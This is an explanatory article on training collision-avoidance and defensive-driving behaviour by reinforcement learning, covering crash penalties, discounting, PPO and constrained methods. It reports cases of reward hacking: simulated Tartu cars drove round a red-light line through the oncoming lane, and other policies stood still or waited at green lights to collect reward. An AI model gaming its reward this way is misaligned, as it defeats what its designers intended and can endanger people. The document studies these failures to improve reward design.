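# Reinforcement learning for collision avoidance and defensive manoeuvring in self-driving vehicles, drones and robots

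## What does it mean to train a safety behaviour by reward?

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program acts, a scoring rule returns a number, and a training algorithm changes the program so that actions with good scores become more likely. Researchers use it to build controllers for cars, drones and robots, and much of that work concerns safety, such as braking for a pedestrian, keeping clear of a lorry or recovering from a skid. The designers specify which outcomes are bad and how bad they are, but not the manoeuvre itself, so the program has to learn through training how to avoid those outcomes.

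### States, actions and rewards

Reinforcement learning usually models a task as a Markov decision process, a sequence of decisions with uncertain outcomes. Kiran, Sobh and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, define it by four parts: a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function that gives the probability of each possible next state, and a reward function that gives a number for each state and action.

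For example, in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) of the University of Tartu in Estonia trained simulated cars on a map of their own city. They used self-play, in which the program under training also drives the other moving cars. Every 0.1 seconds, the car receives the positions and speeds of the nearest 63 objects, the nearest 200 pieces of road, its own speed and the next two waypoints on its route. Its action combines one of seven accelerations, from −4 to 4 m/s², with one of thirteen steering angles. The simulator's physics is the transition function. Reaching a waypoint adds 0.25 points to the reward, and hitting another vehicle at 10 m/s subtracts up to 2. Smaller terms cover factors such as comfort and lane position.

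The policy is the function that turns what the car observes into an action. It is usually a neural network, and during training it usually gives probabilities for different actions instead of a single choice, such as a 10% chance of braking hard and a 30% chance of braking gently.

"Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on anything earlier. A single set of readings from real sensors rarely contains enough information for this to hold. One laser scan does not show whether a car is sliding, so *ReBound* (Honda, Kada and Hosogaya, 2026), which trains a 1/10-scale model car, gives the policy the last three sets of readings at once.

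Training maximises the return, which is the sum of all rewards from now on, with later ones shrunk by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

The value function V(s) is the average return the policy will collect from state s onward. A neural network estimates it from experience because the simulator does not supply it. When a car is heading for a wall, its state has a low value well before the car touches the wall.

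### What discounting does to distant danger

At ten steps a second and a discount factor of γ = 0.99, a crash five seconds ahead is 50 steps away, so its penalty is multiplied by 0.99⁵⁰, or about 0.61. The penalty for a crash twenty seconds ahead is multiplied by about 0.13. With the Tartu point values, a 2-point collision twenty seconds away would count for about 0.27 points, hardly more than reaching one waypoint now.

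How far ahead a discount factor makes an agent look depends on the length of the time step. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, collected both values for ten published driving studies, mostly by writing to the researchers, since only one of the ten papers had fully specified its problem. Eight studies used a discount factor of 0.99, though for one of them the first author only suspected this. Their time steps ranged from 33 milliseconds to 2 seconds, so the same factor gave very different degrees of foresight. The percentages below are calculated from the settings that Knox and colleagues list. CARLA is an open driving simulator.

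| Task | Time step | γ | Weight of an event 5 s ahead | 20 s ahead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Town driving in CARLA | 0.1 s | 0.9 | 0.5% | practically 0 |
| Car racing game | 0.033 s | 0.99 | 22% | 0.2% |
| Town driving in CARLA | 0.1 s | 0.99 | 61% | 13% |
| Town driving in CARLA, each action held for four frames | 0.4 s | 0.99 | 88% | 61% |
| Lane-change decisions | 2 s | 0.99 | 98% | 90% |
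| Driving through a crowd | 0.1 s | 1 | 100% | 100% |

Whether 13% is too little depends on how early the car has to act. The policy chooses again at every step, and the discounted penalty grows as the crash comes closer. A car at 30 m/s that brakes at 8 m/s² needs about 56 metres to stop, a distance it would cover in just under two seconds without braking. At the last moment when braking can still prevent the crash, and with ten steps a second, the crash counts at about 83% of its penalty if γ = 0.99 and about 14% if γ = 0.9. So 0.99 looks adequate for emergency braking, but 0.9 looks risky unless the penalty is large. Even 0.99 heavily discounts the penalty for choices whose danger appears much later, such as the speed at which to approach a blind bend on a long descent.

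Designers discount mostly for practical reasons. *Super-Human Performance in Gran Turismo Sport Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a racing study, uses discounting to reduce the variance of the reward signal. Knox and colleagues note that the undiscounted sum is generally considered correct for tasks that end, such as a drive, but that nearly everyone discounts anyway because it helps deep networks learn. The discount factor people choose for stable training therefore also determines how much a later crash matters.

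Simulated runs commonly end at a crash, which adds a penalty the designer may not have intended, because the car loses every reward it would have earned afterwards. With γ = 0.99 and a steady 1 point per step, it loses 100 points in addition to any explicit penalty. Honda and colleagues call this the hidden collision penalty. It is defensible for a full-size car, and Sisask and colleagues end the run for their more collision-averse cars on the grounds that a real drive ends there too. But it overstates the loss for a model car that is driving again within seconds. When Honda and colleagues computed returns both ways from the same driving data, the return just before a collision fell almost to zero if the run ended at the crash, but by only about a third if they counted the driving after recovery.

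### One round of training

The Tartu cars learned by proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues at OpenAI introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017). *Beyond the Boundaries of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2024) describes PPO as one of the most popular algorithms of its type.

1. Many copies of the simulator run the current policy for a fixed number of steps and record every state, action and reward. For one of their networks Sisask and colleagues ran 16,384 copies at once. An untrained policy acts more or less at random, so at first the cars hit things constantly.
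2. For each recorded action the algorithm estimates the advantage, meaning how much better the action turned out than the value function had predicted. In the simplest version this is r + γV(s′) − V(s), where s′ is the next state. Suppose the value was 3.0, the car did not brake, it received no reward, and the value is now 2.0 because the car in front has come much closer. The advantage is 0 + 0.99 × 2.0 − 3.0 = −1.02. Not braking was a mistake, and the algorithm can register it before any crash has happened.
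3. The algorithm makes actions with a positive advantage more probable in the states where they occurred, and actions with a negative advantage less probable. It goes over the same batch several times in small steps.
4. It also corrects the value estimates towards the returns that the cars really collected. Then it throws the batch away, and the new policy gathers a fresh one.

PPO's own contribution is to discourage large policy changes in the third step. The algorithm compares each action's new probability with its old one, and once the ratio leaves a band around 1, typically 0.8 to 1.2, further change in the favoured direction no longer improves the objective. If the policy used to brake hard 10% of the time and braking hard went well, there is an incentive to raise that to 12% in this round but no further, though clipping does not prevent a larger change. This limit is useful because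 a batch is a small, noisy sample, and a big step based on a bad estimate can ruin a policy that worked. Schulman and colleagues tested this on seven simulated robot tasks, using a scale where 0 is a random policy and 1 is the best result. The average score was 0.82 with the band at 0.8 to 1.2. Without any limit it was −0.39, worse than random, largely because performance collapsed on one task.

Training by reward works only if the policy sometimes tries something new. Kiran and colleagues describe the trade-off between exploiting actions already known to earn reward and exploring others that may earn more. If a policy has never swerved, its training batches contain no swerves, and the algorithm has no data for estimating whether swerving helps.

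### Three kinds of safety behaviour

People use "collision avoidance" loosely for at least three things, and they pose rather different problems for training by reward.

Avoiding an imminent collision is the narrowest of these behaviours. Kusano, Beatty and colleagues (2022), in *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System*, describe it as urgent evasive action in response to another road user's surprising behaviour, such as running a red light at high speed. The consequence follows within seconds, so it is fairly easy to work out which action caused it, but such situations are rare.

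Defensive driving means leaving a margin, yielding and allowing for other people's errors before there is anything to evade. The University of Delaware's *Defensive Driving* page quotes a US National Safety Council definition that describes driving safely "in spite of the conditions around you and the actions of others", and advises drivers to leave themselves an "out". This behaviour is harder to train by reward because most tailgating doesn't end in a collision. If one close pass in a thousand leads to a collision with a 2-point penalty, a close pass loses 0.002 points on average. That is less than a hundredth of the reward for one waypoint, and training has to detect it in a great deal of noise. Some designers therefore score the margin directly. The reward in *Free Energy Risk Metrics for Systemically Safe AI* (2025) has one term for speed, one for collisions and one for defensive driving.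 The defensive driving term penalises closing in on a nearby car according to the square of the speed difference, because braking distance also grows with the square of speed.

Recovery from loss of control begins when the tyres are already sliding. Ilie, Cabral and Givigi (2026), in *Race to Recovery*, point out that electronic stability control, the standard system that brakes individual wheels, is designed to prevent a skid rather than end one. They count a car as recovered when seven quantities are within set limits: steering angle, sideslip (the angle between where the car points and where it travels), rate of rotation, the rates at which sideslip and rotation are changing, heading error, and distance from the intended path. The limits on the rates of change exclude a spinning car that points straight ahead for an instant. A sensible driving policy almost never gets into a skid by itself,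 so the designers have to start training runs in the middle of one.

### Rules, optimisation and copying

Automatic emergency braking is the most familiar alternative. AASHTO Journal's *NHTSA Finalizes Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate* describes systems that use sensors to detect when a crash with a vehicle or pedestrian ahead is close, and brake if the driver has not. A simple hand-written rule would be "brake fully when the time to collision drops below 1.5 seconds". An engineer can read that rule, argue about the number and test it. But the rule covers only one situation, at the last moment, so each other situation (a cyclist from the side, an icy road, a lorry close behind) needs another rule or an exception.

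Automatic emergency braking is nonetheless widespread, unlike learned controllers. *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026), from the insurer-funded road-safety institute IIHS, reports that carmakers now fit it to nearly all new US vehicles up to 10,000 pounds. Stricter federal requirements, including tests at up to 90 mph behind other vehicles and 45 mph for pedestrians, were due in September 2029. *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (Perez, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the US road-safety regulator proposed delaying them until September 2031.

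Model predictive control, or MPC, replaces the rules with a calculation. The controller uses equations for how the vehicle moves to search for the series of commands that scores best over a short horizon, often about a second. It carries out the first command, then searches again from the vehicle's new state. MPC and reinforcement learning can optimise the same score, but MPC searches while the car drives, whereas reinforcement learning does most of its searching beforehand and stores the result in a network. Near the limit of grip, the live search becomes computationally demanding, and Ilie and colleagues note that this restricts how detailed the model can be, how far ahead the controller looks and how often it runs.

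Honda and colleagues compared the two on simulated tracks with the same reward. Their MPC controller, which planned one second ahead, never crashed on the smallest track, but only because it stopped in front of walls. On two larger circuits it crashed in 100% and 83% of test runs, compared with 30% and 33% for the best learned controller. This is weaker evidence against MPC than it looks, because the MPC's model left out tyre slip (a version with slip was unstable at low speed) and the learned controller also plans. It looks a few steps ahead with a learned model and uses a value function to account for everything after that. The value function is probably a large part of its advantage.

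Imitation learning needs neither a reward nor equations of motion. Its simplest form, behaviour cloning, uses recordings of expert drivers to train a policy to give a high probability to whatever the expert did in each recorded state. This produces natural driving with little effort. *Imitation Is Not Enough* (Lu, Fu et al., 2022), a study from Waymo and Google, identifies two weaknesses. The first is that behaviour cloning is open-loop: during training, the policy's actions have no effect on what it observes next. Once the policy drives by itself, a small steering error puts the car slightly off the expert's line, in a state that the recordings hardly cover, where the next error is likely to be larger. Closed-loop training, in which the policy's actions affect what it observes next, exposes these errors while they can still be corrected. Ordinary reinforcement learning is closed-loop by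 construction.

The other weakness is that recordings of good driving contain no explicit information about what is dangerous. A method that only measures similarity to the expert treats a ten-centimetre deviation in an empty lane the same as one beside a cyclist. A collision penalty distinguishes between them, but designers have to get the reward right. Lu and colleagues also warn that policies trained on reward alone can be technically safe and still drive unnaturally, or get stuck where progress depends on human conventions.

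### Why the crashes happen in simulation

The algorithm needs many runs in which the car braked late and crashed, at different speeds and distances, and similar runs in which it braked in time, to learn that late braking causes crashes. PPO discards each batch after use, so old crashes are of little use for further training. Sisask and colleagues say that learning to drive this way takes far more experience than anyone can safely collect on real roads. One of their networks trained on 630 years' worth of driving and the other on 57 years' worth, in eight to ten days on a single graphics processor.

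Small machines can sometimes learn from real crashes. Honda and colleagues trained a model car on an indoor track about 13 metres round, between walls of flexible hose, at no more than 3 m/s. After each crash a simple controller backed the car away from the wall and it drove on. Training took up to 900 episodes of at most 25 seconds each, or roughly six hours of driving. The finished policy averaged 2.0 m/s, against 1.36 m/s for the same learner when a crash ended the episode, though this comparison rests on one training run per method. The method also assumes that the car survives every collision, which is not a safe assumption for a two-tonne car among pedestrians.

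A simulator can restart instantly after a crash and place the car half a second from a collision as often as the designers like. But the car can also learn behaviour that wouldn't work in reality, a problem known as the sim-to-real gap. Until Sisask and colleagues limited the grip of the tyres, the simulated cars in the early Tartu experiments took sharp bends at speeds no real car could manage.

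## How is "do not crash" turned into a reward?

A simulator can detect when two vehicles overlap, but the designer has to decide how many points to deduct for a crash, whether to deduct any for a near miss, and what happens to the car after a crash.

The simplest method is a sparse penalty, which deducts a fixed number of points at the moment of a crash and nothing at any other time. Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024), in *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, found this form in a dozen driving studies. They object that it penalises a minor bump as much as hitting a pedestrian at speed. Some designers therefore scale the penalty with speed. One formula in the review multiplies a constant by v² + 0.5, so the penalty for a crash at 10 m/s is 67 times the penalty at 1 m/s. This still penalises only crashes, so missing a cyclist by five centimetres scores the same as missing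 by two metres.

A dense penalty subtracts points at every step when the situation is risky. It can depend on distance, as in the Waymo work on imitation, or on the time to collision, which is the gap divided by the closing speed. A common version subtracts the inverse of the time to collision once that time falls below a threshold, so the penalty is 0.5 points at two seconds and 2 points at half a second. Abouelazm and colleagues prefer time to collision because a short gap isn't necessarily dangerous. They recommend combining a dense term with a sparse one. *How to Brake?* (2025), a study of emergency braking, uses this combination.

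### The Tartu reward

The University of Tartu's self-play cars have a sparse penalty for crashes and dense terms for other things. Sisask and colleagues use these terms, where C is a weight that differs from term to term and v is the car's own speed in m/s:

| Event | Points | Range of C |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reaching a waypoint | +0.25 | fixed |
| Hitting another vehicle | −C(1 + 0.1v) | 0 to 1 |
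| Hitting the road border | −C(1 + 0.1v) | 0 to 1 |
| Crossing a red stop line | −C | 0 to 1 |
| Each step with acceleration above 3 m/s² | −C | 0 to 0.01 |
| Each step, by distance from the lane centre | small bonus or penalty | up to 0.0025 |
| Each step, by angle to the lane | tiny bonus, or a penalty for facing the wrong way | up to 0.025 |
| Each step at 2.5 m/s or more along the lane | up to +0.00025 | fixed |

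Nothing in the table penalises coming close to another car. The crash penalty also rises only mildly with speed. With C = 1, it is 2 points at 10 m/s and 4 points at 30 m/s, although the car's kinetic energy is nine times as high at the higher speed.

Each car draws its own reward weights at random, and the network receives them as inputs, so one network learns a range of driving styles. A car with a collision weight near 1 has a strong incentive to avoid other vehicles, while a car with a weight near 0 loses almost no reward by hitting them and is mainly rewarded for following its lane and collecting waypoints. The purpose is to surround each car with varied traffic, including bad drivers.

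The weights did change behaviour. In the last tenth of training, 49% of collisions involved a car with a collision weight below 0.1, although fewer than 20% of pairs of cars included one. Pairs in which both weights were below 0.1 made up 1% of all pairs but 8% of collisions. If one car had a low collision weight, the other car's weight made little difference. Sisask and colleagues attribute this to avoidance being a joint effort. Raising the weight for the road border stopped helping at about 0.25.

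### The price of a crash

Any finite penalty sets an exchange rate between crashes and progress. Suppose a Tartu car with C = 1 is stuck behind a slow lorry at 10 m/s. Overtaking earns one waypoint, 0.25 points, and the rest of the drive is worth 1 point. A crash costs 2 points and ends the drive. If p is the probability of crashing, the two options are worth:

- waiting: 1
- overtaking: (1 − p)(0.25 + 1) − 2p = 1.25 − 3.25p

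Overtaking and not overtaking have equal expected returns when the crash risk is p = 0.25/3.25, or 7.7%. Below that risk, the policy with the highest return overtakes. In general, the break-even risk is g/(g + F + P), where g is the gain from overtaking, F is the value of future reward and P is the crash penalty. Raising the penalty from 2 to 20 points lowers the break-even risk only to 1.2%. Lowering it to one in a million would require a penalty of about 250,000 points.

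The example overstates the break-even risk, because waiting usually delays a waypoint rather than losing it. If the car would reach the same waypoint five seconds later and γ is 0.99, the break-even risk falls to about 3%, which is still far too high for one overtaking manoeuvre. The network doesn't calculate this risk, and a real training run may leave it more or less cautious than the optimum, but the reward pushes it towards accepting risks of this size.

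The same sum shows how random weights make cars drive differently. In Tartu, a crash ends the run only if the collision weight is at least 0.5, so a car with a lower weight receives the penalty but can still collect later rewards.

| Collision weight C | Penalty at 10 m/s | Crash ends the run | Break-even crash risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | no | 56% |
| 0.4 | 0.8 | no | 24% |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | yes | 11% |
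| 1.0 | 2.0 | yes | 7.7% |

Knox and colleagues published a version of this test in 2021. They compared three drives: one that reaches its destination, one that crashes halfway, and one in which the car never leaves its parking space. Of the nine published rewards whose undiscounted returns they could estimate, seven gave the crash a higher return than staying parked. They then calculated how many kilometres per collision a policy would need for driving to score better than staying parked. Even under the strictest of the nine, a policy could crash 2,000 times as often as their rough estimate for a legally drunk American aged 16 or 17 and still score better than staying parked. One of the nine came from a racing game, where real-world safety is the wrong standard, but the others were meant for driving.

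The Tartu reward does a little better on the parking test, at least on short drives. If we ignore the small terms, a car with C = 1 that passes four waypoints and crashes at 10 m/s scores 1 − 2 = −1, which is worse than staying parked. If it crashes after nine waypoints, it scores +0.25, so on a longer drive crashing would score higher than staying parked.

Knox and colleagues suggest expressing every outcome in money, which gives the designer a defensible ratio between a death and a minute saved. The US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020, so a one-in-a-million risk of killing someone would cost $11.60. However, this method doesn't make the reward any easier to learn from.

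### Ending the run

The jump in the table between C = 0.4 and C = 0.5 comes mostly from ending the run, which cuts off future reward. The break-even risk is about 20% at a weight of 0.49 and 11% at 0.5, although the explicit penalty is almost the same. Sisask and colleagues make sure that only a crash has this effect. Their runs also stop after 20 to 40 seconds, but then the algorithm adds the value function's estimate for the final state, as if the drive continued.

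Ending a run at a collision punishes the agent only if the rest of the run would have earned a positive total reward. Hao (2026), in *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation*, trained a simulated robot arm to reach a target behind two pillars, with a reward that subtracted points at every step for distance and time. When a collision ended the run, the arm trained without a dense safety term ended up colliding in 100% of runs. Hao does not give a cause, but a likely one is that crashing early stopped the losses. Abouelazm and colleagues describe the same problem in driving, using an example from Knox and colleagues in which an obstacle blocks the lane and the car loses points for every second it waits. After a long enough wait, driving into the obstacle loses fewer points than continuing to wait.

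*Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (Cornelisse, Pandya and colleagues, 2025) compares three ways a simulator can treat a crashed car. Letting the car drive on gives it varied experience, but means it can crash and still reach its goal. Stopping it in place is closest to reality but leaves wrecks for other cars to get round. Removing it is simple but makes some later situations hard to reach in training. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) stops crashed cars in place, along with cars that leave the road or run a red light.

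### Why a huge penalty backfires

If 2 points is too cheap, the obvious remedy is 2,000. The trouble is that an untrained car crashes almost every time it moves.

Suppose that reaching the goal earns 1 point, a crash loses P points and standing still earns nothing. If every drive ends either at the goal or in a crash, driving scores better on average than standing still only when the crash risk is below 1/(1 + P). With a penalty of 0.75, the figure Cornelisse and colleagues use, that threshold is 57%. With a penalty of 20 it is 4.8%, and with 1,000 it is 0.1%. A beginner that crashes in half its attempts can improve under the first penalty. Under the other two, it scores best by staying parked, which gives it no driving experience to learn from.

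Cornelisse and colleagues explain how a crash penalty can teach cars to freeze. Random driving hits a road edge far more often than it reaches a goal, so the value function becomes pessimistic and most advantages are negative. PPO then lowers the probability of the actions that preceded them, such as accelerating, and the cars can freeze. More random exploration early in training helps. Removing crashed cars without a penalty also helps, because a crash then yields zero instead of a negative reward, and the first accidental successes stand out.

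Large penalties also amplify the noise that rare crashes bring into training. Suppose an overtaking manoeuvre ends in a crash once in 1,000 attempts on average and the penalty for a crash is 1,000 points, so that the average penalty is 1 point per attempt. About 37% of batches of 1,000 attempts will contain no crash, which makes overtaking look safe, and about 18% will contain two, which makes it look twice as dangerous as it is. *How to Brake?* keeps its risk terms within a finite range to keep training stable.

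Knox and colleagues accept that a strict penalty can stop a beginner from improving, but they don't think this justifies a lenient reward. A crash is equally bad however well the car currently drives, even though the best penalty for learning changes with its skill. They propose fixing the true penalty at a level that would be acceptable on a real road, starting training with a much smaller one, and raising it as the car improves. This seems like the right approach to try first, though they did not test it.

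### Paying for closeness

Hao's experiment shows what a dense penalty can do that a bigger crash penalty cannot. The policy did not observe the pillars at all. It had to learn from the reward where they stood, and they drifted by up to 15 mm. In the main runs a collision did not end the run but cost 0.2 points per step. The dense version added a cost within 80 mm of a pillar's surface:

1.5 × ((80 − d)/80)², where d is the clearance in millimetres

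Passing at 40 mm therefore costs about 0.4 points per step and passing at 10 mm about 1.1.

With only the collision penalty, the arm learned to pass 9.6 mm from the pillars, and with the dense term it learned to pass 47.9 mm from them. On pillars of the size used in training, it reached the target without touching anything in 92.5% of attempts with only the collision penalty and 94.3% with the dense term, which is not a significant difference. Hao then tested the same policies after increasing the pillars' radius from 30 to 55 mm. The success rate fell to 9.5% for the collision-only policies, but only to 89.4% for those with the dense term. The policies with the dense term took paths that were about 19% longer.

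Hao also tried making the collision penalty 25 and 50 times larger instead. The average clearance was 9.9 mm and 17.3 mm, and only one and two out of ten runs, respectively, succeeded at least half the time on the thickest pillars. All 30 runs with the dense term did. This makes sense because once the arm reliably misses the pillar, it no longer incurs the penalty and gains no reward by moving further away. The experiment covers one simulated task with a fixed layout, so the numbers won't carry over to cars, but the reasoning isn't specific to robot arms.

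*REAP* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a study of parking, provides weaker evidence for the same conclusion. Its reward has two safety terms. One penalises an action according to how much of the car's predicted path over the next half-second lies in collision. The other scores clearance as √d, with d in metres and capped at 1, and rewards or penalises the car by the change in that score. Moving from 1 metre to half a metre from an obstacle lowers the score by 0.29, and moving the remaining half-metre lowers it by 0.71. In simulated standard parking spaces, the car collided in 11.5% of attempts with both terms, 16.5% without the clearance term and 15.0% without the predictive term. If each percentage comes from 200 attempts, as in the study's main comparison, the differences are ten and seven collisions, which could be partly due to chance.

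The objection to dense terms is that they specify how the car should drive instead of what it should achieve. Knox and colleagues judged that 13 of the 19 driving studies they reviewed did this, with bonuses for keeping to the lane centre or penalties for changing lanes. A penalty for changing lanes also discourages the car from moving away from an erratic pedestrian.

Hao cites a result by Ng, Harada and Russell that an extra reward can guide learning without changing the best policy if it has the form γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), where Φ is any score for states. With γ = 1, the terms cancel along the route and leave only the final state's score minus the first state's, so no detour can collect extra points. Hao's term deliberately lacks this form because the aim was to change which path is best. Changing the best path seems legitimate when the designer wants the margin for its own sake, but it is harder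 to defend for lane-centre bonuses, which are only a guess about what good driving looks like.

### What went wrong in Tartu

Sisask and colleagues aimed to follow the method of Gigaflow, an earlier self-play system, and tested their cars on the same benchmarks. They set every reward weight to its maximum, so the results below describe the most cautious driver the network had learned. Their Transformer network collided less than their other network. CARLA's driving score, which has a maximum of 100, is the share of the route completed multiplied by a factor that shrinks with each infraction. The Gigaflow figures are the ones Sisask and colleagues quote.

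| CARLA benchmark | Driving score, Tartu Transformer | Driving score, Gigaflow | Vehicle collision rate, Tartu | Vehicle collision rate, Gigaflow | Red-light violation rate, Tartu | Red-light violation rate, Gigaflow |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Leaderboard 1.0 | 29 | 93 | 0.02 | 0.07 | 2.20 | 0.01 |
| LAV | 17 | 99 | 0.04 | 0.00 | 3.66 | 0.00 |
| Longest6 | 23 | 92 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 2.82 | 0.04 |

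The collision rates are broadly similar, but the driving scores differ widely, and red lights account for much of the gap. Collision rates did differ in Waymax, a simulator that Sisask and colleagues ran on recorded Waymo scenes. The Transformer collided in 2.20% of scenarios there and Gigaflow in 0.43%.

Sisask and colleagues inspected 110 of the red-light violations. About 84% came from a difference in definitions: the car had already crossed the stop line when the light changed, which was not penalised in training but counts as a violation in CARLA if the car has not fully entered the junction. The remaining 16% were reward hacking. The training simulator represents a red light as a coloured line across the lane entering the junction and penalises cars for touching it. The cars had learned to swerve into the oncoming lane, drive round the end of the line and cross on red without penalty,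 which is more dangerous than running the light in their own lane. Sisask and colleagues suggest adding a penalty for driving through the junction while the light is red. They also note that Gigaflow, as far as they know, modelled its lights in much the same way and had almost no violations, so the loophole may not be the whole explanation.

The car ran stop signs because the designers attached no penalty to driving over stop lines. The Tartu map stores stop signs and yield signs as the same kind of line, and most of the real ones are yield signs. In 62% of 117 recorded stop-sign violations, the car had nobody to give way to. In 24%, it gave way before or after the line instead of at it. In the other 14%, it drove on and created a dangerous situation. *MindDrive* (2025), which trains a driving model with penalties for four kinds of event, reports that adding one for stop signs clearly improved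 overall performance.

Sisask and colleagues used the Tartu map to test what the cars had learned from the crash penalty alone. They set up 63 encounters in which a car on a main road and a car behind a stop line would collide if neither reacted. There were no collisions, but in 59% of cases the car on the main road gave way even though it had priority. Hiding the stop lines from the cars changed the outcome in only one of the 63 encounters. At crosswalks, the cars stopped for 39% of waiting pedestrians. When a pedestrian was already crossing, they gave way in 85% of cases, mostly by driving past behind the person. A crash penalty can teach cars to sort out who goes first, but the reward is the same whichever car does, so they have no incentive to learn who legally has priority.

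This works as long as all the cars have learned to drive the same way. In CARLA, where the other cars follow different rules, a car driven by the Tartu policy sometimes pulled out to overtake in front of oncoming traffic. It and the oncoming car both braked and then stayed where they were.

### Fewer terms, or no exchange rate

Most driving rewards are still weighted sums of several terms. *A Survey of Deep RL and IL for Autonomous Driving Policy Learning* (2021) found these terms hard to balance, and designers mostly do it by trial and error. All eight research groups that described their process to Knox and colleagues had adjusted the reward until the car drove acceptably. Trial and error can hide a bad reward, because the designer stops once the behaviour looks fine under one algorithm and one length of training.

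*CaRL* (Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues, 2025) instead uses fewer reward terms. The car earns points only for the percentage of the route it completes. During a minor infraction such as speeding, those points are multiplied by a factor below 1. A collision ends the run and also deducts 1 point. Jaeger and colleagues kept this penalty small so that a car early in training would not score worse by driving than by staying still.

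They compared this simple reward with an older, popular one that gave the car points at every step for having the right speed, position and direction. Some cars trained with the older reward learned to wait at green lights. The right speed at a red light is zero, so a stationary car earned full points there, and waiting through the short green phase let it do so again at the next red. With small training batches, the older reward still did better, with a driving score of 34 against 21. With batches four times as large, its score fell to 2 because the cars had learned to stand still on many routes, while the simple reward's score rose to 38. With 30 times as much experience and still larger batches, the simple reward reached 64.

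The CaRL reward would nevertheless fail the parking test. A car that crashes halfway collects 50 points and loses 1, so it ends 49 points ahead of a car that never moved. The later in the route a car crashes, the less remaining reward it forfeits. Jaeger and colleagues chose these numbers so that a policy could learn from them, and the good results suggest that learnability matters a great deal in practice. But it is hard to tell from a good score under this reward how much crash risk the policy will take to save time.

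Abouelazm and colleagues discuss ways to avoid using weights to trade one goal against another. A lexicographic ordering ranks the goals and compares options on the most important one first, so no amount of progress can make up for a crash. Applied strictly, this would keep the car parked, since every drive carries some risk, so designers have to set a threshold for each goal by hand. Rulebooks, which rank traffic rules by priority, need no weights either, and researchers have used them in planners for self-driving cars. Constrained reinforcement learning removes the collision rate from the reward and sets a limit on it instead.

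## Can collision avoidance be made a limit the policy may not cross?

Collision avoidance can be made a strict limit only in a qualified sense. Constrained reinforcement learning can keep the average crash rate below a set figure, but individual crashes can still happen. A safety filter checks every action while the machine is moving and sometimes comes with a proof that no collision will happen, but the proof applies to a simplified model of the machine and its surroundings.

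### A limit on the average

Constrained reinforcement learning gives each policy two separate scores. The return measures qualities such as progress and comfort, and the cost measures harm, for example 1 point per crash. Training searches for the policy with the highest average return among those whose average cost per drive is at most a limit d. With d = 0.01, up to one drive in a hundred may end in a crash.

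The Lagrangian method is a simple way to do this. It subtracts λ points for each unit of cost, just like an ordinary crash penalty, but the algorithm sets λ (the Lagrange multiplier) by itself. *Integrating LTL Constraints into PPO for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) combines it with PPO and updates λ after each round of training:

λ ← max(0, λ + η(C − d))

C is the average cost in the latest batch, and η determines how fast λ changes. While C is above the limit, λ rises and crashes are penalised more heavily. When C is below the limit, λ falls and reward has more influence on the policy.

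Training still weighs crashes against progress, but the designer now chooses an acceptable crash rate instead of a crash penalty. That seems like an improvement, since people can discuss a crash rate without knowing the rest of the reward. Untrained policies that crash constantly are still a problem, though. Suppose d = 0.01, η = 10 and λ starts at zero. An untrained car that crashes in half its drives raises λ by 4.9 in one round. If reaching the goal earns 1 point, driving now scores better than standing still only when the crash risk is below 17%, so the car may learn to stay parked. A parked car doesn't crash, so λ then falls, but only by 0.1 per round. A smaller η avoids the jump but lets the policy break the limit for longer.

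*Lyapunov-based Safe Policy Optimization for Continuous Control* (2019) reports that the Lagrangian method often breaks the limit during training, because the current λ may be too low to produce a safe policy. This is harmless in a simulator but matters for a robot that learns on real hardware.

Constrained policy optimisation (CPO) tries to keep each update within the cost limit, d. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that CPO estimates how a small change to the network would alter both return and cost. Among the changes whose predicted cost stays under d, it picks the one with the highest predicted return, then checks the step before accepting it. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) reports that CPO needs more computation than standard methods and depends on reliable cost estimates. Such estimates are hard to get when crashes are so rare that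 many batches contain none.

A policy can also meet the limit and still be dangerous in predictable conditions. If 1% of the training drives take place in fog, a policy that crashes on every foggy drive and no others has an average cost of 0.01.

### From an average to a probability

The average is even less informative when the cost counts unsafe time steps instead of crashes. An average of one unsafe step per episode could mean a brief violation in every episode, or a hundred unsafe steps in one episode out of a hundred. In *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) aim to limit the probability that an episode contains any violation. When they limited that probability directly, learning tended to stall, possibly because the signal was too sparse. They therefore limit the average number of unsafe steps per episode to a small number δ.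 If the average is at most 0.05, no more than 5% of episodes can contain a violation. They also add a small cost near the edge of the safe region, which gives the policy a training signal before a violation occurs.

Their algorithm checks each change PPO proposes to the network, instead of using a penalty weight or multiplier. It predicts the cost after the change, with an extra allowance for large steps. If the predicted cost is acceptable, the algorithm keeps the change. Otherwise, it substitutes the closest acceptable change or, if there is none, takes a step that lowers the cost.

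Mestres and colleagues tested this on a Unitree G1 humanoid robot, with separate policies for walking, squatting and crawling. The walking robot had to keep its base at least 0.67 metres high, its roll and pitch within set limits, and its centre of pressure within the area its feet supported. In simulation it broke these limits far less often than a robot trained by ordinary PPO, and ended up with a similar reward. On the squatting task, the new method beat CPO on both safety and reward. It was safer than the Lagrangian version of PPO at about the same reward. However, ordinary PPO with a well-chosen safety penalty did about as well, so the new method's main advantage seems to be that it avoids the search for that penalty, which differed a lot between tasks.

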